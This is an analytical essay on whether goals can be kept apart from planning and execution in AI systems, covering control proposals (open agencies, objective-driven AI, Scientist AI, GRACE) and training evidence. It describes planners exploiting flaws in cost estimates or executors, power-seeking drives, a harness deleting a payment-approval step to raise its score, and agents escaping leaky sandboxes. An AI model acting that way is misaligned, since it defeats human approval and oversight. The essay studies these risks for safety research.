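The user's original request could be another source of goals. Sun and colleagues wrote their executor prompt to match the official UI-TARS code but don't say whether the prompt includes the request. A prompt template for a related model, in Volcengine's *doubao-1.5-ui-tars* (2025), has a slot for the user's instruction, which CODA could fill with either the request or the plan. The executor's formula omits the request, but its prompt could still include it, since the planner's formula also omits the request and the planner's prompt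 includes it.

Even without the request, the executor could often infer the task from the history. Suppose the user wants to set the date in the astronomy program Celestia, and earlier plans mention this, but the latest plan names the wrong menu. An executor that follows its plan opens that menu. One that has inferred the task might open the Time menu instead. The user would be pleased, but the executor would have acted on an aim that the latest plan didn't give it. It isn't neutral with respect to the plan, although it may be neutral with respect to the user's request. Dayan and Hinton prevented this kind of bypass by hiding the higher task from their sub-managers.

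CODA's success rates can't distinguish these two kinds of executor, because a good plan and the user's task usually call for the same click. Engineers could tell them apart by giving the executor a history that points to one task and a plan that points to another, then checking which task its click serves. Repeating this with many such pairs and varied plans would also test retargetability. In the reported results, the same executor worked with plans for algebra, biochemistry, mapping and astronomy software, but this is only indirect evidence of retargetability.

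Sun and colleagues train only the planner and leave the executor's weights unchanged. For each situation, the planner writes several plans, and the executor turns each one into an action. Each plan's reward depends on whether its action is of the right type and how closely the action's details, such as the position of a click, match those of an action already labelled as correct.

A plan affects the score only through the action that follows. If the executor tends to misread some phrase, the planner can score higher by learning to avoid the phrase or to exploit the misreading. Its plans may gradually become tailored to this particular executor, much as the booking model adapted to the search model's wrong prices. An engineer could replace UI-TARS-1.5 with another executor without changing the interface, but the new executor might respond differently to the same plans.

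## Safety proposals that depend on the separation

When CODA's executor departs from its plan, the usual result is a wrong click. Several researchers want to use a similar separation to keep far more capable systems under human control, so a failure there would matter more. Four of their designs differ in where the goal is located and in how much the designers have to assume about the trained parts.

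### Open agencies

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an "open agency" in which planning, choosing, doing and auditing are separate roles. It is an alternative to the single powerful agent imagined in much writing on AI risk, which plans in private and then acts on its plans. Generative models receive the goal as a prompt and produce many alternative plans, most of which go unused. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help with the choice. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors follow the results and prompt revisions. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thinks a single agent may be adequate for driving or board games. He also mentions travel planning, where making the reservations is the bounded task, so the trip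 system is roughly a small open agency.

In this design, people set the goal, and every model may be opaque. Drexler still expects the plans to be descriptions that the next component can act on, rather than a network's internal vectors. A latent channel like the one in Figure's Helix would not meet this requirement. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection, but he is less sure that people will always be able to follow the plans.

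Drexler's safety argument depends on separate roles and on planners that can be given different goals. An agent with a fixed goal may protect it, but he argues that a planning model works on whatever goal the prompt contains and so has no goal of its own to protect. He expects imperfect alignment and doesn't assume full neutrality, so he relies on small steps, limited budgets and several independent checks to contain failures.

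Drexler stresses that his design describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so the same large model could in principle be planner, critic and booking agent. Dividing the labour doesn't require weaker models. But if one model fills every role, only the wrapper separates them. The wrapper can give each copy a different prompt, deny the planner access to the payment service and discard rejected plans, but it can't give the copies different preferences, because they have the same weights. If the model favours one hotel chain, the planner proposes that chain's hotels and the critic rates them highly.

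If each critic overlooks a harmful plan one time in ten, three critics whose errors are independent will all overlook it one time in a thousand, but three copies of a model with a shared blind spot may all overlook it one time in ten. The design therefore also needs the models' private preferences to differ from role to role, which none of the four properties covers. Drexler does call for diverse and independent critics. Different prompts or further training might make copies of one model diverse enough, but he offers no test for this.

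Drexler's description of the planners is also out of date. He wrote when DALL·E 2 was a current image generator, and he described language models as generators that don't seek goals. He added that they could play characters who do, and that some of these characters had threatened people. Developers now routinely train language models by reward to complete tasks, which can encode goals in their weights.

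Drexler also thought that the gains from merging the roles would be illusory. Yet on the document questions that Xu and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4 did much better alone than as a planner for other models, so some developers will be tempted to merge the roles. Drexler accepts that dangerous single agents may appear anyway. He says that making it impossible for them to achieve catastrophic goals could take human coordination that is difficult to reach.

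### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build the separation into the AI's own structure. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an AI made of distinct modules. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a hard-wired module called the intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate discomfort, such as damage or the violation of a built-in constraint. Another module, the critic, is trained to predict future values of this cost. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) also uses the critic to implement subgoals, which makes the critic the adjustable part of the objective.

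To plan, the system considers a sequence of actions and has a learned world model predict the state that follows each one:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

It then picks the sequence with the lowest total cost, Σₜ C(sₜ), where C combines the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate. A delivery robot might compare a short route through a crowd with a longer one around it. The short route saves energy, but an intrinsic cost for running people over would make its total cost far higher.

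Crest Africa quotes a 2025 statement in which LeCun proposes building AI that can act only to pursue the goals people set for it, and only within fixed guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he called such systems safe by construction and compared making AI safe to making aeroplanes safe. This strong claim holds only if the system has all four properties: the costs are the only route by which goals reach the planner, changing the costs redirects all of the system's behaviour, and neither the planner nor the world model has aims of its own. However, the world model and the critic are both opaque learned components.

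LeCun's slides also describe training a fast policy to copy the actions the system has planned for a task, so that it does not have to plan every time. If engineers later change a cost function, the planner uses the new one immediately, but the fast policy keeps acting on the old one until someone retrains it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that LeCun has left out the hardest part. LeCun's paper suggests what the intrinsic cost might cover, including pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company, but doesn't specify how to compute it. Byrnes points out that some of these drives would work against human control. A robot that feels discomfort when its battery runs low has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger and pain wouldn't help much, because almost any aim, even designing a better solar cell, gives an AI similar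 reasons to seek power.

A cost that rewards kindness is harder still to specify. Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze its weights and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. But the network might well give top scores to a scene Byrnes imagines, in which people strapped to beds and kept on drugs thank the robot for every dose.

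Freezing the network stops it from changing, but doesn't make it accurate about scenes unlike the ones that people rated. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike any that the system has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with a low estimated cost. If C is the cost that people intended and e is the error in the learned estimate, the planner minimises

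C(plan) + e(plan)

A plan can therefore be chosen because it is good or because the estimate badly overrates it, and a wider search finds more overrated plans. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI enjoys films of happy people and edits them until its own cost network scores the images wrongly.

This objection would apply even if all four properties held. An AI that pursues exactly the objective it receives is only as safe as that objective. Byrnes takes human kindness as evidence that a suitable cost function exists. He guesses that the brain's version would fit into a few thousand lines of pseudocode at most, but nobody knows what those lines are.

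In the discussion, a commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal vectors as input instead of raw video. Byrnes wondered how this could work, since the world model keeps learning and its vectors may change their meaning, while the cost function has to stay fixed. A cost term that once responded to people in pain could later respond to something else. If engineers update the cost function to keep up, it is no longer immutable. The goal would then have its own module in the code, but its meaning would depend on a learned component.

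Byrnes still sees value in the modules. Even if each is an unreadable mass of numbers, engineers know where it is stored, what role it plays and how training updates it, which gives them more ways to intervene. Another commenter doubted that the labels would stay accurate, because values and planning could leak into the world model unless someone prevented it. Byrnes is more worried that every module could work as intended and the resulting plan could still be harmful.

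LeCun's recent remarks mostly concern a different barrier, the sandboxes (closed environments) meant to contain AI agents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He replied that the agents had done what people asked and that their sandboxes were leaky. In Seoul later that October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). If he is right about the incidents, they are a reason to build better sandboxes. They are little evidence of whether fixed cost modules would work, because OpenAI's agents weren't built with them.

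### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would rather leave goals out of the trained model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, introduces this idea as Scientist AI. The paper identifies three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. A Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. It answers questions with probabilities and should output only its best estimate.

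*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in detail. The trained part, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and all the data.

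As one safeguard, the developers would rewrite most of the training text as a record that somebody said something, because a model that learns to continue human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

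Another safeguard, consequence-invariance, forbids training that rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Otherwise a model might score better by making the world easier to predict. Developers also cannot choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on how well they performed after release. They can add later events to a new dataset, but only as ordinary records for a future training run.

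People set any goals, through a wrapper of ordinary code that Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. The Predictor is opaque, and the safety argument depends above all on its neutrality. The scaffold also contains a guardrail. People specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of H by α or more:

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

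Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of H at 1 percent if the system withholds the answer and 2 percent if the system releases it. Releasing it raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. The same check can apply to actions, such as installing a software patch that an agent has proposed.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much extra risk even behind the guardrail:

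P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in training favours them. But they give no measured values, and they acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one grants the condition on C. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. They do not rule out a hidden optimiser in the weights, though they argue that it would have to keep up a pattern of errors that training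 penalises.

Even an honest predictor may have to choose between forecasts, because a forecast can affect what happens. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive may calm its customers, so either could come true. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

The main objection is that a wrapper can turn a predictor into an agent, much as lc's paperclip program did with an oracle. At each step, the wrapper carries out the action that the Predictor rates most likely to achieve a goal g:

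choose the action a with the highest Q(g | do a)

The Predictor needs no goal of its own, so it is useful for any goal g, including a harmful one. Improving the Predictor also makes the agent more capable.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this use, and their proof doesn't cover the safety of agentic scaffolds. They respond that any agency would be in code that people can read and audit, with a guardrail on what it does. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights, but it doesn't restrain someone who writes a different scaffold without the guardrail.

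An agent also takes many steps. With α = 0.5, a guardrail would allow twenty actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4. If these increases add up, a 1-in-100,000 chance of harm rises to about 3 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the total risk stays acceptable.

The scaffold may not be readable either if it includes another learned component. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a possible guardrail for any agentic system, however its developers built it. In that role, the Predictor filters the actions of an opaque agent that may have its own aims. The agent still chooses which actions to propose, so it could search for ones whose harm the Predictor underestimates, much as Byrnes's planner searches for errors in its cost estimate.

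### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, assume much less about the model they want to contain. Their complaint is that most AI agents combine the pursuit of a goal and the limits on that pursuit in one opaque policy. When such an agent makes a bad decision, nobody can find the consideration that decided it, dispute it and correct it. GRACE divides each decision into three steps:

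permitted = MoralModule(o)

proposal = DecisionModule(permitted, o)

action = Guard(proposal, permitted, o)

Here o is what the system currently observes. The decision module contains the original agent, which can have almost any design, including an opaque one. The moral module must reason in explicit logic from rules that people can read. It works with types of action, such as protecting a patient's privacy. The decision module chooses a particular action to propose, and the guard checks whether it fits a permitted type.

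Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect sensitive information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because the message reveals his location, the privacy rule bars the assistant from telling anyone where he is, and it does nothing. A moral advisor, who could be a human overseer, objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

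In a second case, the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule favours reporting the risk, and the rule about wishes favours not intervening. The module does not rank the two rules, so it permits both actions and the opaque decision module chooses between them. If the decision module chooses to report the risk, the guard can check that it is calling an emergency number.

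Jahn and colleagues present this as a sensible use of the opaque model, since it can estimate how serious the danger is. But it also lets a private preference settle the hardest case. If training had given the assistant a slight preference for doing whatever keeps patients using it, the assistant could act on it, and the guard would have no reason to object to either choice. The advisor could rank the two rules only after noticing the problem.

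The moral module limits how the agent pursues its goal, while the goal itself stays in the decision module. GRACE's safety argument therefore depends on having one part decide what is allowed and another choose what to do, and on every action passing through the guard. The agent doesn't have to be neutral or retargetable. Much then depends on the guard correctly determining whether a particular action belongs to a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues say this check may be exact in some settings and at best probabilistic in others.

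The rules apply to statements such as "harm is foreseeable", but the patient writes in ordinary language, so a trained model will probably also be needed to translate the message before the rules can be applied. If the translation is wrong, the moral module will produce a clear and logically valid justification for the wrong decision.

GRACE still makes faults easier to trace than a stack in which both models are opaque. If the trip system books a bad hotel, an engineer can read the main model's note but not the computation that produced it. In GRACE, when the advisor rejects an action, the moral module can check whether that type of action was on the permitted list. If it was, the module's rules were wrong; otherwise, the decision module broke the rules and the guard failed to stop it. The advisor can also correct a rule without retraining the agent.

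So far, GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how reliable the full system is, how much it reduces performance and how well it incorporates advice from real overseers. In the trip system, GRACE could enforce the 900-euro limit with a readable rule, but the booking worker could still choose the hotel chain it favours whenever one of the chain's hotels fell within the budget.

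## Why training mixes goals into knowledge and planning

Unlike GRACE, Drexler's and LeCun's designs need trained parts that will work towards whatever goal they receive. The main reason to doubt that ordinary training produces such parts is an argument about efficiency, with three premises:

1. Training rewards a system's overall performance. It gives no credit for keeping goals, knowledge and planning in separate places.
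2. For the same amount of computing, a system usually performs better if its parts share information, including information about the goal.
3. When engineers train the parts together, corrections pass from one part to the next, so any part can change to suit the goal.

If all three hold, information about the goal ends up in the world model and the planner, whatever the designer's diagram shows.

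The first premise is a fair description of standard training. Suppose a system has five modules and gives a right answer only when all five work correctly. If the third is excellent and the fifth is poor, the overall score is bad, and because training doesn't score each module separately, the update may change the third as well as the fifth.

The second premise is easiest to see in how a world model sorts things into categories. A model of Paris hotels that had to serve every possible goal would need to record the colour of the wallpaper and the number of stairs. If it only serves travellers who want somewhere cheap and quiet, it can sort hotels by price and noise and drop the rest. The planner then has less to search through, but the categories already reflect the travellers' preferences.

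Beren Millidge makes the general case in *orthogonality is expensive*. The orthogonality thesis, a standard idea in writing on AI risk, is that designers could build an AI of almost any intelligence with almost any goal. Millidge distinguishes this from orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one AI to switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, which is close to retargetability. An AI with a separate planner, world model and reward function would have this ability, because engineers could swap any of the three parts.

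A planner that compares every possible sequence of actions is slow. With four possible actions and ten steps to look ahead, it has to compare 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences before each move. A policy trained for one goal stores the results of that work in its weights and picks an action in a single pass, but it may be very bad at any other goal. An agent trained on reward alone, with no separate world model, is even less flexible, because it learns only what helps it get that reward. Engineers can't later recover knowledge from it that it never learned.

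Millidge's argument is about efficiency, so it implies that systems will mix goals into knowledge and planning to varying degrees. He expects real systems to fall somewhere between full separation and full specialisation, and he leaves open where a very capable AI would fall.

### A world model with no red room

An example world has four rooms. A hall has a left door into a red room and a right door into a blue room, and both of those rooms lead to a fourth. The agent earns 1 point for entering the fourth room, and each step of delay multiplies the point's value by 0.9. The red and blue rooms each have a value of 1, because the next step from either one earns the point. The hall has a value of 0.9, whichever door the agent takes.

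Now suppose engineers train a world model only to predict these values. The model can treat the red and blue rooms as a single middle room, and every prediction will still be correct. Later, the engineers want the agent to go to the red room, so they need a reward of 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue one. But the model has one state for both, so any reward defined on its states gives the two rooms the same number. The planner therefore rates both doors equally, and an agent that picks between them at random finds the red room half the time. A better planner wouldn't help, because the planner already works correctly and the model doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

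Limited capacity pushes the model to merge the rooms, but nothing forces it to. A large network may well keep track of colour, since training doesn't penalise it for doing so.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when such a shortcut is harmless. A planner commonly updates its estimate of a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

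T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

Here v is the current estimate, π is the policy that picks action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount, which is 0.9 in the example. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the sets. The merged model is value equivalent to the true four-room world as long as every v in the set gives the red and blue rooms the same value. If v is instead 1 in the red room and 0 elsewhere, the update in the true world gives 0.9 for the left door and 0 for the right door, but the merged model gives both doors the same number.

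Each independent function added to the set rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues prove that the transition predictions of the remaining models can vary in at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

dimensions, for |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions. With four rooms, two actions and two policies, this limit is 24 for one value function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four. At zero, only the true model is left. Training on enough different goals can therefore force a world model to be accurate for all of them, which counts against any claim that mixing is inevitable. But on this formula, a world with a million states could need a million independent value functions.

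Grimm and colleagues also tested the idea on small tasks, including a standard four-room maze and a ball-catching game. They limited the size of the world models and trained some for value equivalence and others to predict the next state. In both tasks, policies learned from the value-equivalent models did better at every size tested, especially when the models were small. This supports the second premise, at least when model capacity is limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that a model trained this way can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task, which is an advantage as long as the task stays the same.

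### What MuZero's model is good for

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a world model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes three learned functions. The first turns observations into an internal state. The second takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward. The third gives each state a value and a set of action probabilities. Training scores the model on its rewards, values and probabilities, but not on whether it can reproduce the board or screen.

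*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a planner can rely on such a model. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander for a million, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions produced in the real game.

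The errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew as the sequences approached ten steps, or five in Breakout, even when the agent followed its usual policy. They were also larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents learned later, so searching harder with an early model would not have found those policies.

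He and colleagues then tested planning by replacing MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside its learned model, and running the search with and without guidance from the learned policy. The unguided search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true rules of the game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guided search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

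He and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. If so, the model and policy depend on each other even though the diagram shows them as separate. Swapping in a policy for a different goal would probably lead the search to actions for which the model is unreliable. This is an inference, because they never changed the reward. They also caution that their results may not carry over to other algorithms, particularly those with extra training signals.

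### Goals that one network learns to send to another

In MuZero, the mixing happens inside one agent, but the third premise matters just as much in a stack, where one network sends goals to another. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built a neural version of Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy for video games. A Manager network sends a goal vector to a Worker network, which chooses the moves. Engineers could train the pair as one network, passing corrections from the Worker's moves back through the goal into the Manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this would "deprive Manager's goals g of any semantic meaning" and turn them into ordinary internal variables.

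They therefore blocked those corrections. A goal in their system is a direction in the Manager's internal map of game states, and the Worker earns extra reward for moving that way:

r_t = (1/c) · Σᵢ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

Here s_t is the state at time t, g is a goal, and c is ten steps. The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the requested direction, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The Manager learns separately, from the game's score, which directions tend to lead to good results. The goal therefore has a meaning that doesn't depend on the Worker, and an engineer can calculate whether the Worker has followed it.

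A version trained in the conventional way, with corrections from the Worker and no reward for following goals, did significantly worse. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the full system scored up to 2,600 points, while a single network of about the same size stayed at 400 for hundreds of rounds of training. The single network did better on Seaquest and Breakout, where quick reactions matter more. These results pose a problem for the second premise, because blocking a training signal improved performance in several games that need long-term planning.

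The separation was still partial. The Manager and Worker share the network that processes the screen, and the Worker is rewarded for scoring in the game as well as for following the Manager's goals. Dayan and Hinton had hidden the task's reward from the lower levels of their system. When Vezhnevets and colleagues hid the game's reward from the Worker, their system did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full one. Their best Worker is therefore not neutral, because it always pursues the game's score as well as the Manager's latest goal.

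Research on options shows what can happen when training can reshape the boundary between setting goals and carrying them out. An option is a smaller policy with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door, then hand back control", and a controller chooses among the options. The option-critic method, also from 2017, learns the controller, the options and the stopping rules together from reward. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, such systems tend to degenerate in one of two ways. Either one option performs the whole task, or the controller switches options at every step and so in effect directs each action. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) attributes the collapse to an agent being able to solve a single task without options.

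Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, asked why option-critic still improves when it has more options. They used a four-room maze of 104 cells in which every step carries the same penalty. The stopping rule compares the current option with the best one available. Since the current option can never be better than the best, training only pushes the rule towards stopping. Liu and Jing then forced every option to stop after one step, so that none could pursue anything for longer. The improvement hardly changed. With one option, the average number of steps to the goal was 963. With eight, it fell to 117 with learned stopping and 122 with forced stopping.

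The options acted as backups for one another. Each had settled on a bad action in about 60 percent of places, but as Liu and Jing added options, the share of places where every option had failed fell from 59 percent to 4 percent. A single option trained with more random exploration needed only 36.5 steps. The eight options were closer to repeated attempts at one skill than to eight separate skills, though they would look separate on a diagram.

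Designers can try to counteract the collapse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) reports that option-critic's creators added a penalty for switching between options, but it still lists a general solution as an open problem. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) describes a method that rewards the controller for choosing options of varied lengths and makes each option's training depend less on the controller. The simplest remedy, according to *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), is to supervise the controller and the options separately. This requires someone to decide in advance what each option is for.

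### Vectors and words in robots

Figure trains the two networks in its Helix robots jointly, through the vector that connects them, which is what Vezhnevets and colleagues warned about. System 1, the network that moves the robot, also estimates how much of the task is complete, so its output helps determine when the goal counts as achieved. The robots still respond to new commands and can pick up thousands of objects they never encountered in training. However, Helix has no equivalent of the Manager's cosine, which would let an engineer calculate whether System 1 followed the vector.

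*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model sends instructions in words to a separate action model. An engineer can read an instruction, replace it or send it to another action model. The reasoning model also keeps the broad abilities of a general-purpose model. But words carry less detail than vectors. "Pick up the cup" doesn't give the angle of the handle, so the action model has to work that out from its own cameras. Corrections also pass back less directly through a sentence than through a vector.

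*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, examines what those corrections do to the model that receives them. Its robots combine a vision-language model with a smaller network, the action expert, which generates the movements. The action expert starts with random weights, and its corrections appear to disrupt what the larger model has already learned. One robot trained this way was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the larger model protected its knowledge but left the robot with 0 percent performance, because that model had never learned from robot data.

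The solution is to block the action expert's corrections from reaching the larger model, and to train the larger model to predict a coarser, coded version of the movements. The resulting robot follows the command and moves quickly. An earlier robot, whose large model generated the coded movements itself, needed about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion.

This is direct evidence for the third premise, because corrections from one part changed how another part worked. Those corrections damaged the larger model's understanding of language, but the experiments don't show goals leaking into it. The barrier also blocks only one route, since information about movement still enters the larger model through the coded version.

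### Systems that accept a new reward

Some researchers avoid specialisation by training a system for goals it hasn't yet received. One method, successor features, assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of known features of the world. For each action, the agent learns ψ, the discounted amount of each feature it can expect to encounter afterwards. The value of the action is then ψ · w, where w is the list of weights, and changing w changes the goal.

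In the four-room world, suppose the features are entering the fourth room and entering the red room. Then ψ is (0.9, 1) for the left door and (0.9, 0) for the right door. Under the old goal, w = (1, 0), both doors score 0.9. With w = (0, 1), the left door scores 1 and the right door scores 0, so the agent goes to the red room without further training. With w = (1, −0.5), it heads for the fourth room through the blue room.

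The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features (*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, 2026). If the list has no feature for colour, no choice of w can express "reach the red room", so someone has to anticipate what future goals might refer to.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, have the system learn the features as well. Their forward-backward method trains two networks, F and B, without any rewards, so that

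F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

predicts how much time the agent will later spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal vector z. To set a new goal, engineers multiply its reward by B, average the result over stored experience to get z, and have the agent take the action with the highest F · z. With perfect training, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward. In practice, the method worked on mazes, the game Ms. Pacman and a simulated robot arm.

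This is good evidence that a trained system need not be tied to one goal. It also shows that a system can be retargetable without having separate parts. F contains both predictions about the world and a way of acting for every goal, so an engineer can easily change the goal but has no separate planner to replace. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training "pseudo reward-free" because F is trained on goal vectors throughout.

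Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that this flexible method may not give the best performance on any particular reward and that it treats a reward unrelated to B as zero. About 100 dimensions were enough for their navigation tasks. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs at least one dimension for every pair of state and action. That means at least eight for four rooms and two actions, and infinitely many for a robot that moves continuously. With fewer dimensions, the errors can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

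Zheng and colleagues also found that F and the policy depend on each other during training, which can prevent training from converging. Their simpler version learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once. Its results were 24 percent better on average, but it is no longer meant to learn the best policy for every goal.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that engineers who know which goals are likely should specialise again by fitting the features to those goals, and that there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be optimal. Features fitted this way would presumably serve unexpected goals less well.

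Large language models may be a more practical example of partial retargetability. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that these models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a person might have. The commenter guessed that some of this flexibility survives later training by reward, but offered no test.

Freezing a part, as CODA's developers did with its executor, is the easiest way to keep training from adding new goals to it. But a frozen executor keeps any goals from its earlier training, and it can't learn anything it lacks, which was the problem with the frozen robot model.

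### Wrappers that a model rewrites

The wrapper has so far been the part of a stack that people write by hand. Several projects from 2026 give this job to a model as well. They call the wrapper a harness, and *HGM-Dual* (2026) defines it as the prompts, tools and workflow around a model whose weights stay fixed. The best harness H* is the one with the highest expected score:

H* = argmax E[J(x, H(x))]

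Here x is a task, H(x) is the system's output, and J is the score for that output. The formula has no term for keeping goals separate from execution, so the first premise of the efficiency argument applies.

In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code and records of earlier attempts and proposes a new wrapper. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model inside the wrapper proposes the changes. The system groups the model's failures into patterns, the model suggests limited edits, and accepted edits go into the next version. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adds an outer loop in which another agent rewrites the procedure for improving wrappers.

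In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), for example, a search produced a wrapper for a budget-approval task that gives a small language model a fixed plan, a reduced set of tools and a check that stops it from looping. This moves some of the planning from the model into the wrapper's code. A wrapper with a fixed plan for approving budgets is unlikely to be much use for anything else, and this is the same trade-off that Millidge describes in trained networks.

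The system in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) starts with a wrapper that contains no complete strategy and learns one from experience. It uses one set of tasks for learning, a second to decide whether to accept each new version, and a third for the final test. This helps catch a wrapper that has adapted only to its practice tasks. But the measure is still the success rate, so a change that helps on all three sets can pass even if it removes a boundary the designers wanted.

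Suppose a model rewrites the trip system's wrapper to increase the share of trips the system books. If 5 percent of users never answer the request to approve payment, deleting the request could raise the score by up to 5 percentage points. The search would favour that edit unless the score counted unapproved payments as failures or the engineers prevented the model from editing the payment code. A rewritten wrapper is easier to inspect than retrained weights because it consists of text and code, so an engineer who compares the old and new versions can see that the approval request is gone.

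## What happens when one learned model directs another

An engineer can read the notes in the trip system as easily as the wrapper's code, but it is harder to tell whether a note still matches what the user wanted. The main model writes the note partly from the user's request and partly from what it learned in training, and the booking worker then has only the note to work from.

### How a task changes when a model rewrites it

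*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to simple questions at this step. Each request asked for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. Some facts were old enough for the models to have learned in training, and others were too recent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model in four arrangements. In the first two, a model either answered from memory or worked as a single agent and searched the web itself. In the other two, an orchestrator without web access wrote tasks for executors, copies of the same model that could search. Each executor received only its task and some standing instructions, and returned only a final answer. The orchestrator had to delegate every question in one of these arrangements, and could choose whether to delegate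 in the other. The table shows average accuracy across all models and types of question.

| Arrangement | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation lowered scores by at most 3 points on older facts but by 9 to 11 points on recent ones, even though the delegated systems could make more searches. For five books, a single agent could make ten searches, while an orchestrator could call executors ten times and each executor could search twice.

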